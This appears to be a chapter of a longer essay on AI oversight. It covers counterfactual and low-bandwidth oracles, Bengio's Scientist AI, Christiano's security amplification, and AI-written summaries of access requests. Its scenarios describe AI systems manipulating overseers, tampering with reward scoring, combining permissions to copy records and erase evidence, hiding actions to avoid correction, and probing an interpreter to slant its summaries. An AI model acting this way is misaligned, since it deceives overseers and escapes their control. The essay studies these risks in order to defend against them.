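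In Wei Dai's winning entry, the oracle tells police where to find evidence of the most serious crime now under way or being planned. Its answer is a pair of coordinates and a place to look, such as a basement or a browser history. Police search there, and the oracle's reward depends on how serious a crime they uncover. If the coordinates pick out squares ten metres wide, the Earth's land alone has about 1.5 trillion of them, or 40 bits, so nobody could vet each one. The entry's safety comes mostly from the form of the answer, since it is hard to make an argument in coordinates, and from the police's ability to check what they find. The entry does not protect the people whose homes police search when the oracle is wrong.

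Another of his entries is closer to the server case. The oracle names a line in a program and a type of bug, and experts look for that bug there. With 100,000 lines and ten types of bug, there are a million possible answers, or about 20 bits. The oracle cannot explain the bug, but the experts can read and test the line it names, as the engineer could with her log.

Armstrong admits in *Contest* that this restriction prevents people from asking whatever they like or holding a long discussion to clarify their terms. One contestant submitted a dozen questions, including which global risk people neglect and which direction of work on AI safety is best, and learned that the low-bandwidth oracle could answer none of them without a list of answers. Others had to explain how anyone would score the answer by the end of the episode.

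Because the oracle must choose from a list, it also cannot suggest anything its questioners have not thought of. If the engineer lists five possible causes and the real one is a sixth, the oracle will still name one of the five. If she adds "none of these" as an option, she can learn that her list is incomplete, but not what is missing.

### A list of permissions

The engineer could try this with the AI's request for access. She lists four options: no access, the error log, one table of customer records for an hour, and the whole database. She asks which is the narrowest that would let the AI repair the fault. If she grants the option it names and the repair succeeds, she learns that this permission was enough, but not whether a narrower one would have been. An oracle rewarded for successful repairs would always name the whole database.

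According to the research on scoring advice that *Beyond Self-Resolution* reviews, honesty is strictly the best policy for an adviser whose advice determines the decision only if the decision-maker chooses partly at random and gives every option some chance. A research institute can fund a random project at little risk, but the engineer would occasionally have to open the whole database purely by chance.

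*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a method that does not require random choices. Two AIs predict the result of every option, and one loses whatever score the other gains, so neither benefits from steering the decision. This works only if nothing but the scores is at stake, because two AIs that could both benefit from access would again have a reason to cooperate.

The engineer could also build a copy of the server with invented customer records and try each of the four permissions on it. She would learn which permission is enough for the repair, but not what the AI would do with real records.

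## Answers scored only when nobody reads them

A vetted list limits what an oracle can write, but the oracle may still have a reason to influence its readers. A *counterfactual oracle*, by contrast, can write an answer of any length, but its reward never depends on what people do after reading it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) presents this design alongside the low-bandwidth oracle.

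### Hiding a few answers at random

If people always shut an oracle down before reading its answer, it has nothing to gain by manipulating them, but it also has no reason to answer well. The counterfactual oracle design gives it a reason by randomly choosing which answers to score. Most of the time, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people then read its answer. Occasionally, perhaps once in 100 questions, nobody reads the answer. Instead, a program stores it, waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for being close. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this rare event an *erasure*.

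An answer that talked an engineer into releasing the oracle would earn it nothing, because she reads answers only in the cases where the reward is zero. In an erasure, there is no reader to persuade. The oracle can therefore raise its reward only by being accurate when nobody is reading. The formula is:

R = I_E S(F, *o*)

*R* is the reward, *E* is the erasure, and *I_E* equals 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise. *F* is the quantity people asked about, such as the hours a repair will take. The oracle's answer is *o*, and *S* is the rule that scores it against the outcome. Making erasures rarer shrinks the average reward for every answer by the same factor, so it does not change which answer is best.

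S should be a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the highest average score to an oracle that reports its true expectation of F. The usual choice is negative squared error, −(F − *o*)². Suppose a repair has a 75% chance of taking 2 hours and a 25% chance of taking 10, so the expected time is 4 hours.

| Oracle's answer | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 64 = 16 |
| 4 hours | 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 36 = 12 |
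| 5 hours | 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 25 = 13 |

The average squared error is the variance of F plus the squared distance between the answer and the expectation. The oracle controls only the distance, which it can reduce to zero by answering honestly. A different rule can favour a different answer. If the penalty were the plain distance between F and *o*, the oracle would do best by saying 2 hours.

All of this depends on the oracle being unable to tamper with the scoring program. It has little opportunity to do so if the program only compares two numbers, but much more if the program grades essays. The random draw must be equally secure. Under squared error, a hidden answer can only lose reward and a published one always earns zero, so an oracle that could influence the draw would make sure its answers were always published.

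### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on forecasts that change what they predict. They invented 26 companies whose profits would be 25, 24 and so on down to 0 if nobody saw a forecast. A neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units learned to predict each company's profit from the erasures alone. When a forecast was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the company earned 70% of its undisturbed profit plus 60% of the forecast.

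For the company with an undisturbed profit of 6, publication has these effects:

| Published forecast | Actual profit |
|---|---|
| 6 | 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 4.2 + 4.68 = 8.88 |
| 10.5 | 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5 |

The counterfactual oracle answers 6, which is right if nobody reads it and 1.8 too low if people do. The *self-confirming prediction*, which comes true if it is published, is 10.5. An oracle rewarded for accuracy after publication would announce 10.5, which would add 4.5 to the company's profit.

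The network's error fell to zero in the erasures but not on published forecasts. If each company comes up equally often, even a perfect counterfactual oracle would have a mean squared error of about 19 on published forecasts, because every actual profit would be 30% higher than predicted. The experiment confirms that training on erasures teaches the network to predict the intended quantity. It cannot show that a more capable oracle would be safe, because this network could not plan or manipulate anyone.

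Each of these companies has only one self-confirming forecast. When there are several, as for the startup founder, the scoring can favour one of them. In an example from Rubi and Johannes, announcing either an 80% or a 30% chance of some event would make that figure correct. The average squared error would be 0.16 for the first announcement and 0.21 for the second, so an oracle scored on published answers would announce 80% whether the event was good or bad for people. Rubi and Johannes fear that the most predictable futures may be ones in which humans are dead or under the control of a hostile AI. A counterfactual oracle is scored only on hidden answers, which cannot bring about either future.

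### Questions that a program can score

People must specify each question precisely enough for a program to score the answer from a source they chose beforehand. But Armstrong and O'Rourke allow many questions in a single episode, and the reward is the sum of the scores.

They also give a rule for scoring an oracle when it is asked which outcome is most likely and how likely it is. In one version the reward is 2F*o* − *o*², where *o* is the probability the oracle states and F is 1 if the outcome it named occurs and 0 otherwise. An oracle that thinks a fault has a 60% chance of coming from a disk and a 30% chance of coming from the network gets an average reward of 0.36 for naming the disk and 0.09 for naming the network, if it states those probabilities. The engineer does not have to list the possible causes, so the oracle can name one she had not thought of, which a low-bandwidth oracle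 could not do.

An explanation is harder to score than a cause. The engineer could ask the oracle to predict the report that a colleague will write after the repair, and a program could compare the two texts. This might give a newcomer the whole explanation that a yes-or-no oracle cannot give. But the oracle would also repeat whatever was wrong with the report. If another AI drafted the report and filled it with arguments for more access, the oracle would pass those arguments on to the engineer, even though it was not trying to persuade her.

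People also have to obtain a real-world outcome when the answer is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answers are useful only if doctors still test the treatment after an answer is erased, so that the program has a result to score it against.

People also may not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If the first oracle predicts that they will, its answer will describe a world in which they have read the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes doubt that users would obey this rule, because users will still want to know the answer and can reword the question. Answers to related questions can also reveal a hidden answer. For example, investors may be able to infer much of a hidden forecast for a company from a published forecast for its main supplier.

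Training is slow because the oracle learns only from answers hidden from people. If one answer in 100 is hidden, 500 scored examples require about 50,000 questions. Hiding more answers speeds up training but leaves people without advice more often.

### A forecast compared with a request

The oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer, which is an advantage when the answer is a warning. Suppose the engineer asks how many customer records the fault will damage by Friday, and the oracle's answer is 40,000. She repairs the server on Wednesday and loses none. An oracle scored on what actually happened would lose reward for this useful warning, but a counterfactual oracle would not, because it is scored only when nobody reads its answer.

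The design works much less well when the engineer has to decide whether to give an AI access to the customer database. The AI that repairs the server gains from access, so she would have to consult a separate counterfactual oracle. She could ask it, "Will the repair succeed if I grant access?" But whenever an answer was erased, somebody would have to grant access without reading it, or the program would have nothing to score. A company with 200 such requests a year that hid one answer in 100 would make two blind grants a year and need 250 years to collect 500 examples. If it hid one in ten, it would need only 25 years but would make 20 blind grants a year, and human approval is supposed to prevent such decisions.

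The engineer could instead refuse access after every erasure. The oracle could then learn to predict what happens when she refuses, but not what happens when she agrees. This would still help her, because she could check the AI's claims about the harm a refusal would cause against a forecast from a system with nothing to gain.

Some outcomes of a grant are also easier to measure than others. A program can record within an hour that the server works again, but it may never detect that the AI kept a copy of the customer records, or may detect it only after the episode has ended. An oracle scored only on the repair would give accurate answers about the benefit of access but none about the main risk.

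### Oracles that predict one another

Hiding one oracle's answer does not hide other oracles' answers. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its own answer but people did read the other's.

Investors in the company with a profit of 6 might respond in the same way to whichever forecast they can see. In that case, if the second oracle is going to say 6, the first should say 7.8. The second should then say 8.88, and the two answers keep rising until both reach 10.5. Together, the oracles produce the self-confirming prediction that each was designed to avoid. If there are several self-confirming predictions, the pair could settle on any of them.

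A reader of Rubi and Johannes's post suggested that each oracle should predict a world in which nobody can ever read any oracle's answer. Another reader objected that people who got no answer from one oracle would build another that worked. The first reader replied that the restriction should hold in the imagined world like a law of nature. That would remove the problem, but nobody can create such a world even occasionally, so there would be no outcomes to train on. Rubi and Johannes admit they do not know how to train an oracle for the similar case in which oracles cannot exist. They also suggest imagining a world in which a simple forecaster with fixed answers replaces the oracle, so the chain of predictions ends after one step.

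If the people who run the oracles know about each other, they could use a single random draw to hide all the answers together. Both oracles would then predict a profit of 6. If each answer had its own one-in-100 draw, both would be hidden only once in 10,000 questions. A shared draw requires rival companies to cooperate, and it fails if somebody runs an oracle they do not know about.

### Whether training produces the intended motive

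Training may not produce the goal that the reward describes, as with the low-bandwidth oracle. Rubi and Johannes describe an oracle that tries to maximize its total accuracy over every question it will ever answer. It could distort its answers to attract a rapid stream of easy questions, even though each answer is supposed to be about a world where nobody reads it.

One commenter thought this worry exaggerated, because oracles would obviously treat each prediction in isolation by default. An author replied that this was more likely than not, but that nothing in training pushes the oracle towards it. The post also gives a reason for optimism, which is that training may favour an oracle that simply reports its estimates, because this takes fewer calculations than first working out which report would score best.

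If training gives a counterfactual oracle the wrong motive, it can send people any text, whereas a vetted list of answers would still limit the damage. Designers who are unsure of the motive could also limit the oracle's answers, but they would lose the long answers that made this design attractive.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and his colleagues want a predictor with no stake in how people use its answers, but their design does not depend on hiding answers from people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduces the design, *Scientist AI*, and notes that it resembles earlier oracles. One part of the system proposes theories to explain its data, and another uses them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The theories and data determine a single correct probability for each question, so a perfect system could not choose a different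 answer to influence someone. A real system only approximates that probability.

Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, has since developed a formal argument for the design. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require *consequence-invariant* training, in which the predictor learns from a fixed set of records and no reward or selection depends on what its answers cause. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match to be right. Consequence-invariant training would never reward the predictor for making its own predictions come true.

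The records also distinguish facts from claims. A reading from the server's error log would count as a fact. If an AI wrote, "I need the customer database," only the fact that it wrote this would be recorded, and the predictor would estimate whether the claim was true. The predictor would therefore treat a persuasive message as one more piece of evidence. LawZero expects this to weaken tricks such as telling the system to ignore its instructions, but says this needs more study. The formal argument does not cover such attacks.

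Scientist AI also handles published forecasts differently. A separate program decides what to release, and looks for an answer *q* that satisfies:

*q* = Q(*y* | *x*, do(published answer = *q*))

*Q* is the predictor's estimate of the probability that statement *y* is true in context *x*, and "do" means that the program publishes *q*. The published answer must therefore remain correct after people have read it. For the company in the experiment, this rule would give a profit of 10.5, which is the number investors need if they want to know what the company will earn. A counterfactual oracle would give 6, which is the number for someone who wants to know how the company would do without the publicity.

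If several answers satisfy the rule, the program chooses between them by written criteria, such as a lower predicted risk of harm. Rubi and Johannes warn that choosing the better future for humanity brings back the problem of giving an AI the right goals, which oracles were meant to avoid. Bengio and colleagues at least let people audit the criteria, but they admit that deciding what counts as harm remains very difficult.

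The same program withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted risk of harm too much. The engineer could apply a similar check to the AI's request by comparing the chance of a leak if she grants access with the chance if she refuses. The predictor learns from past records, so she would not need blind grants, but she would have to trust it to generalise from those records to this AI and this database. *AI Safety* (2026), which uses the example of an AI that proposes a software patch, recommends surrounding the predictor with independent verification and operational controls.

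Bengio and colleagues' main result limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by how far their answers depart from the honest ones. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. As an illustration, if the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R_shell is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C_bad is small because training never rewards such coordination.

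The design is not yet complete, since the paper sets requirements for sorting facts from claims but provides no finished algorithm. The argument also covers only one predictor at a time, so it does not settle what happens when several interact, as the two counterfactual oracles did. Rob Wiblin, introducing a podcast interview with Bengio, reports that critics doubt the approach would be technically solid in practice and fear it will arrive too late to matter. Bengio answers that it need not cost more than current methods and that developers could build it in stages.

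The most important limit for the engineer is that the result does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A predictor with no hidden goal could still underestimate the risk of a leak, and mistakenly granting one request would be enough to expose the customer records.

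## An overseer who reads only small pieces of text

Oracle designs limit what an AI writes. Another approach lets an AI write any amount but gives each person only a small piece to read, ideally one too short to mislead anybody. The idea grew out of *iterated amplification*, a training method described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). A person called the *overseer* splits a hard question into easier ones, gives them to several copies of an AI assistant, and combines the answers. Developers then train a new assistant to reach the combined answer directly. The overseer uses copies of the new assistant on harder questions, and the cycle repeats. OpenAI suggests that this method might be needed for tasks too complicated for a person to perform or judge as a whole, such as managing every detail of a large computer network's security.

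### Why each person reads so little

Christiano's forum post *Universality and security amplification* defines an *attack* as a sequence of messages, such as a clever argument, that makes an agent (a person or an AI) stop behaving cooperatively. If each overseer misbehaves purely by chance on one day in a million, the rest of a large group can outvote the one who does. But adding overseers does not help against an attack, because ten copies of Christiano would all fall for an argument that convinced one of them. *Security amplification* is the problem of combining cooperative agents into a group that is harder to attack than any single member.

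Christiano's solution is to split every message until the pieces are too simple to contain an attack. In his procedure, *meta-execution*, one overseer can ask another "When did [a] happen?", where [a] points to an event that neither has to read about in full. He measures the complexity of a question *Q* by how rarely it would come up innocently:

k(*Q*) = −log μ(*Q*)

Here μ(*Q*) is the probability that a person inventing questions at random, with no bad intent, would produce *Q*. With logarithms to base 2, a question that turns up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits. A long argument that an AI has worded to suit one reader would turn up far less often. Christiano hopes that even the simplest attack is more complex than the questions that nobody needs to split further.

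A piece is simpler than the whole only if it reveals little about the whole. Someone who reads "When did [a] happen?" cannot tell whether the original question was about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. Many different questions lead to this one, so it comes up more often and counts as simpler. Christiano calculates that if each question has 16 parts, each part must leave out about 5 bits of information about the original. The scheme therefore relies on the loss of context for its security, and that same loss makes a request hard to judge. Christiano adds that his formula cannot be the right definition of complexity and that he expects a better one.

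People can also test simple questions in advance, much as they can vet a list of answers. One person who writes a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce 2 million. Christiano suspects that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as by guessing at random, so a team could check the equivalent of 100 million random questions. He feels fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions contain no attack and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, and he does not know where in between attacks would begin. Even if they searched 1,000 times as efficiently as by guessing, those ten people would need about 5 × 10²⁰ years to cover 10³⁰ questions.

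### Low-bandwidth and high-bandwidth oversight

William Saunders noticed in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) that people discussing the method had two different overseers in mind. A *high-bandwidth overseer* has between 15 minutes and a day, reads as much as time allows, and accepts any request in ordinary language. A *low-bandwidth overseer* may read only inputs from a fixed, finite set. This limit applies to the original question and to helpers' answers, although the overseer can pass on material without reading it.

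Saunders converted Christiano's two figures into amounts of text and image:

| Type of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |

The last row assumes that each English word carries less than 3 bits. At Shannon's estimate of about 1 bit per character, the range would be roughly 4 to 17 words.

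The overseer has so few possible inputs that developers could record its response to every one and replace the overseer with the resulting table. Saunders therefore argues that anyone who doubts that many copies of such a table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could.

A high-bandwidth overseer can apply common sense, and developers could try a version of this approach today. However, as more copies of the overseer work on a problem, it becomes more likely that one of them reads something that corrupts it and then passes the attack to the others. Saunders believes that Christiano's optimism is about low-bandwidth oversight. He warns that people may find the high-bandwidth version plausible, take Christiano's confidence as further support, and become too confident in both versions.

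### What a reader of fragments cannot know

Christiano admits that some abilities are lost when tasks are split into small pieces. A translator who never sees a whole sentence will translate it badly, and after enough splitting the system may not know French at all and be able only to recommend a dictionary. He proposes to split tasks anyway and accept an "impoverished overseer", who can answer only the billion most common questions. The system would have to get its knowledge of French from outside sources and learn when to trust them.

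Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, argues that the same loss affects the overseer's ability to help people at all. Being *corrigible* here roughly means helping the user and keeping them in control. Like translation, this may be a skill that people can apply to a whole request but cannot write down. An overseer who sees only fragments has to follow instructions, and will take an ambiguous phrase literally without noticing its other meaning. If a user asks a system with this kind of overseer to make some money, it might hack into a bank because nothing in the fragments showed that the user would object.

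The discussion under the post also covers how to find mistakes afterwards. A programmer who notices a bad translation can trace the error back through the program, but no reader of fragments sees enough of the result to notice that it is wrong. Saunders suggested starting from a final answer known to be wrong and asking how each smaller answer should have differed. This could help after a customer complains about a translation, but an engineer may not learn that she granted a bad request until the records have leaked.

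Christiano is more hopeful because of a game he played three times, in which two debaters argue about what an image shows. One says it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then supports that with simpler claims about lines and angles. If they still disagree about a single pixel, the judge may look at it. Christiano thinks the honest debater can win quite easily, so small pieces should be enough to classify images. A reply to Saunders's post objects that this works only for differences people can explain. Most people can tell two similar faces apart without being able to say how, so an honest debater would not know which pixel to point to.

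### Replies to Wei Dai

Saunders answered that the limit applies only to what overseers read while they work, so they could still prepare by studying AI safety for a long time and practising on questions designed to trick them. They could also follow a manual on how requests can go wrong when people split them. Wei Dai replied that instructions detailed enough to catch ambiguity in fragments would amount to an algorithm, so the overseers would be "human transistors" and developers might as well run the algorithm on a computer. Christiano thought that amplification could still make a far too slow algorithm practical, and that a person reading short inputs can still do much more than hand-written code. But he agreed that a small set of simple questions could not reliably detect ambiguities and errors by itself.

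Christiano also argued that an AI that hacks a bank because it misunderstood its user is incompetent, whereas one that hides the hack to avoid correction is not corrigible. He wants to rule out the second kind of behaviour first and expects competence to grow with more rounds of amplification. That order makes sense for somebody designing an AI, but it reassures an engineer less when she has to decide on a request today, because overseers who honestly misread the request could still advise her to open the customer database.

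Another participant, zhukeepa, gave examples of knowledge that people use but struggle to pass on. One was the outlook that company founders want a new chief executive to share but cannot explain to an outsider. Christiano accepted that people have a lot of implicit knowledge but did not think an AI must acquire it to be safe. He called Wei Dai's post "a reasonable but not decisive objection". Saunders described the disagreement as a trade-off over how much overseers read. Reading more may make them competent but vulnerable to attack, while reading very little may keep them well-intentioned but unable to do the job. He did not know whether any amount in between would be good enough on both counts.

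A commenter on Saunders's post proposed having high-bandwidth overseers write the instructions for low-bandwidth ones. Another commenter objected that if an attack had corrupted the high-bandwidth overseers, they could hide it in the instructions and corrupt whoever checked them. The proposal could still work if writing the instructions took fewer steps than an attack usually needs to appear. For example, a process with 10¹⁵ overseers might be safe even if one with 10²⁰ was not.

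Christiano has since written that meta-execution cannot provide security amplification on its own, though he still finds the basic approach plausible.

### Splitting a request for network access

Suppose the AI that maintains the company's servers writes a two-page request to connect to all 400 machines on the network for five days, to find out why last night's backup failed. The company splits the request among several people, each of whom answers one question, instead of giving the engineer both pages.

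| Doubt | What one person reads |
|---|---|
| Did the backup fail? | One line of the backup log |
| Is the access wider than the reason requires? | "Reason: one failed backup. Access: 400 machines." |
| Does the access last too long? | "Work: two hours. Access: five days." |
| Can the engineer withdraw it? | One line of the firewall settings |

Readers of the separate pieces can still raise all four doubts, because each depends on one or two short facts. The second and third may even be easier to notice without two pages of explanation around them. None of these readers sees the AI's warning that the company could lose a week of orders, so it can't rush them into agreeing. But a false statement is still false after the message is split. A reader can check a log line, whereas "Work: two hours" may be the AI's own estimate. And if the pieces carry about 6 bits per word, there are more possible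 pieces of this length than Christiano's 10⁸ possible inputs, so a strict low-bandwidth scheme would have to split them further.

Other doubts depend on how several facts fit together. Suppose that the AI got permission on Monday to read the customer records and on Wednesday to delete old logs to free disk space, and now makes a third request. Each request has a good reason and gives no cause for worry on its own, but an overseer who sees all three may realise that the AI could now copy the records to another machine and erase the evidence.

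The company could ask people to examine every combination of permissions. Twenty permissions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, which a small team could review, but a hundred permissions form 161,700 groups of three. An AI could help review them, but someone would still have to decide that combinations were worth checking, without yet knowing which one was dangerous.

No list of questions can cover everything that might strike an experienced engineer as odd. She might notice that the request arrived just after the colleague who refused a similar one went on holiday, or that this AI has never needed the network to repair a backup. She might also call somebody without being able to say what bothers her. Splitting the request into pieces keeps her from forming such suspicions, though it also keeps her from refusing a good request because of a groundless one. A newcomer loses less from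 the split, because he does not yet know what is normal and has to work from a checklist anyway.

### Ought's tests with people

The research organisation Ought ran experiments on whether people who each see little of a problem can solve it together. Its *Factored Cognition* project included *relay programming*, in which a team works on a programming puzzle and each member has only ten minutes to contribute. One participant recalled a puzzle that clearly required a fast test for whether a number is prime. A member could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. An overseer could check a log line in a similar way, but it is much harder to work out what an AI could do with all its permissions while seeing only a small part of the problem.

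A later experiment is closer to the task of judging a request. Ought (2020) created short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews and showed each participant a single step, without the review or the other steps. People who judged a claim with no supporting argument did no better than chance at telling whether it was true. With one or two levels of argument, the combined judgments beat chance across a range of settings. The method worked by exposing implausible steps in the arguments for false claims. Ought concludes only that it can tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, and describes the analysis as exploratory, with methodological limitations.

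This is modest evidence that people who read only fragments can catch a request that rests on a false statement, such as a claim that fixing one backup requires access to 400 machines. It provides little evidence about the low-bandwidth version, because a step in an argument can be much longer than the few words that version allows. Saunders expected Ought's work to help mainly by showing whether high-bandwidth splitting succeeds, because if it fails, the low-bandwidth version will fail too. A comparison with people who saw no argument also can't measure how much readers lose by not seeing the whole review.

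The AI's three permissions could be dangerous together even if the reason for each were honest and sufficient. A false claim about a film is different, because the argument for it has to go wrong somewhere, and a reader who checks the right step can find the error. To test whether readers notice harmful combinations, an experimenter would have to plant some among harmless requests, then compare people who read everything with people who read only the pieces.

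## Decision-makers who read a summary instead of the AI's own words

An engineer who reads only fragments of a request may miss how they fit together. A company could instead have someone else read the whole request and give her only a summary, a paraphrase or a completed form. The AI may then write at any length, but its flattery, urgency and well-chosen phrases reach her only if that person repeats them.

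Suppose the AI that maintains the servers writes two pages asking for access to the customer database. A colleague could read them and send the engineer a paragraph. Another AI, an *interpreter*, could write that paragraph. Or a program could ignore the two pages and use the company's own records to fill in a fixed form with the permission the AI wants, how long it would last and which error the server logged. The engineer gets half a page in each case, but the AI's influence over its content differs.

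### The argument that an interpreter adds nothing

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered an interpreter AI in 2012 and concluded that it adds no security. The oracle still influences what the interpreter passes on, and an interpreter that can understand a superintelligent oracle has to be highly capable itself, so people would have another powerful AI to worry about.

The worry about capability applies more to an oracle that explains a new kind of medicine than to the server, because a much weaker AI can summarize two pages about a fault. But the point about content still holds. If the request says "No narrower permission would work", a faithful summary will repeat that claim in a neutral tone that may make it more believable. Rewording does destroy a secret code that depends on the exact words. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) also mentions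 filters that paraphrase an AI's messages as a way to make manipulation less persuasive.

A weak interpreter is also easier to fool. An AI that obtained a copy of the interpreter could test thousands of drafts on it, which it could not do with a human colleague, and submit the one that produced the most favourable summary.

A human colleague who writes the summary may have been misled by the original. Suppose the AI's text misleads one reader in ten. If the engineer accepts whatever her colleague concludes, the AI still succeeds one time in ten. If she is as sceptical of a misled colleague as she would have been of the AI, it succeeds one time in a hundred. She probably chose him because she trusts his judgment, so the real figure is likely nearer one in ten. He helps her much more if he opens the error log and reports what he found, because his summary then contains information the AI did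 not supply.

A program that fills in a form does not need to understand the request, so it can be simple enough for people to check line by line. The AI influences only the fields it fills in and the records it can edit. For an AI that maintains servers, those records may include the error log, so the company would have to keep a copy on a machine the AI cannot change. With that precaution, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's argument has little force against a form. But a form has room only for what its designers expected. If the AI has traced the fault to a failing disk that the monitoring software does not cover, the form will have no field for it, and the engineer may refuse a request she should grant.

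### What AI-written summaries leave out

An AI interpreter costs little and works instantly, so companies will be tempted to use one even where a form would be safer. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) measured how often decisions change when they are based on an AI's summary instead of the full document. An AI took 300 sections in which managers discuss their company's results, all from the quarterly filings of large American companies, and cut each to about 4% of its length. Two other AI models read both the full text and the summary, and judged from each whether to be optimistic, neutral or pessimistic about the company. The summary changed the judgment for 31.5% of the filings. Chance explains some of this, because the models also changed their judgment on 7.0% of filings when they read the full text again.

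The summaries tended to keep the main results and drop the facts that qualified them. Caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% of those in the summaries. Lee and colleagues then restored the missing qualifying facts to the summaries that had changed a judgment. The models returned to their original judgment in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they were given the same number of routine or random facts. A summary of the server request could fail in the same way by keeping "The repair needs the customer table" and dropping "unless someone rebuilds the index by hand".

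Telling the AI to preserve caveats lowered the share of changed judgments from 31.5% to 21.2%. In the best method, an AI compared two summaries with the source and chose one, which lowered the share to 19.5%, still almost three times the rate for rereading. Lee and colleagues did not let this AI edit the summaries, because editing had made the results worse in early trials.

Lee and colleagues compared each judgment only with the same model's judgment of the full text, so a changed judgment is not necessarily worse. When a request is manipulative, the company wants the summary to change the engineer's decision. The loss of caveats is more worrying, because an honest AI's caveats would often lead her to grant less than it asked for.

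A generous length limit may not prevent such losses. In another experiment on company filings, *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) replaced each filing with a model's own notes on it. A disclosure that had influenced the model's decision no longer did, even when the filing was short enough for the model to take notes on it in one piece.

Other evidence suggests that omissions do less harm than these figures imply. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) studies AI assistants that store a user's preferences and then leave out information the user needs for a decision. Another AI played a non-expert user, read the replies and made a plan. Its plans were harmful in 20% of cases after ordinary replies and in 20% to 23% under the other conditions, which included replies of only a few words. The AI playing the user filled the gaps from its own knowledge and was less confident after very short replies. An experienced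 engineer can also fill some gaps, because she knows that databases have indexes and that people can rebuild them. But she can't work out from general knowledge whether this AI tried a narrower permission last night, so a summary that leaves this out does more damage than one that leaves out how indexes work.

### How people respond to a summary

AI models made all of those decisions, and people may react differently. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that AI-written summaries had a different tone from the original in 26.42% of cases. The paper also reports a test in which 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 84% of those who read summaries said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those who read the reviews.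 The university calls this "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points.

The researchers chose reviews whose tone had changed dramatically, for example from negative to positive. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, found such changes in only 1.4% to 2.2% of summaries of Amazon reviews, depending on the model. The 32-point gap therefore shows the effect a badly slanted summary can have, and a typical summary probably has a much smaller one. Most of the models were also small or already old.

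AI summaries also do not always slant the same way. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan) reports that AI summaries of hotel reviews were more positive than the reviews, by 0.23 on average and by up to 0.45 for low-quality hotels. *Information Disclosure and AI* (Holtz) objects that one set of reviews and one model cannot support a claim about AI summaries in general. The Amazon figures support this objection, since three of the four models made reviews more positive about as often as less positive, and the fourth made them less positive more than twice as often as more positive. An engineer therefore cannot correct for the slant with a simple rule such as discounting good news.

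If the decision-maker also reads the original, the order in which she reads the two matters. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants read each product's description, then either an AI summary or customers' reviews, then the other. After each step they rated the product and how likely they were to buy it. Some of the summaries were real ones that Wang and colleagues had reworded to reverse their verdict.

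Summaries had more influence when people read them before the reviews. Reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second, and only reviews could displace a first impression. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. These results are encouraging for an engineer who opens the log after reading a summary, because the log can still change her mind, but less so if she stops at the summary. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful even when the summary had influenced them more, so she may not notice how much the summary has influenced her.

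A summary can influence people without telling them anything new. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), the summaries contained only information from the headlines and extracts that every participant could see. People spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one, so extra reading time does not explain the effect. The size of such effects varies. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* describes a study in which 1,912 people read about two historical events in either a chatbot's summary or a Wikipedia entry. A researcher quoted there calls the effects on opinion "modest".

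More information may protect people from slanted wording, but the evidence is weak. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), students chose between a safe option and a gamble, and could first open cards with further information. Describing the options as gains instead of losses shifted choices by 19 percentage points when students had opened at most one card, and made no clear difference when they had opened more. But students decided how many cards to open, and those who opened more may have been harder to sway anyway.

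None of these experiments replaced a message from an AI that was trying to persuade its reader with a summary. To test the proposal properly, researchers would have to give some people an AI's persuasive request and others a summary of it, then count how many bad requests each group granted and how many good ones it refused.

### A request to accept harmful code

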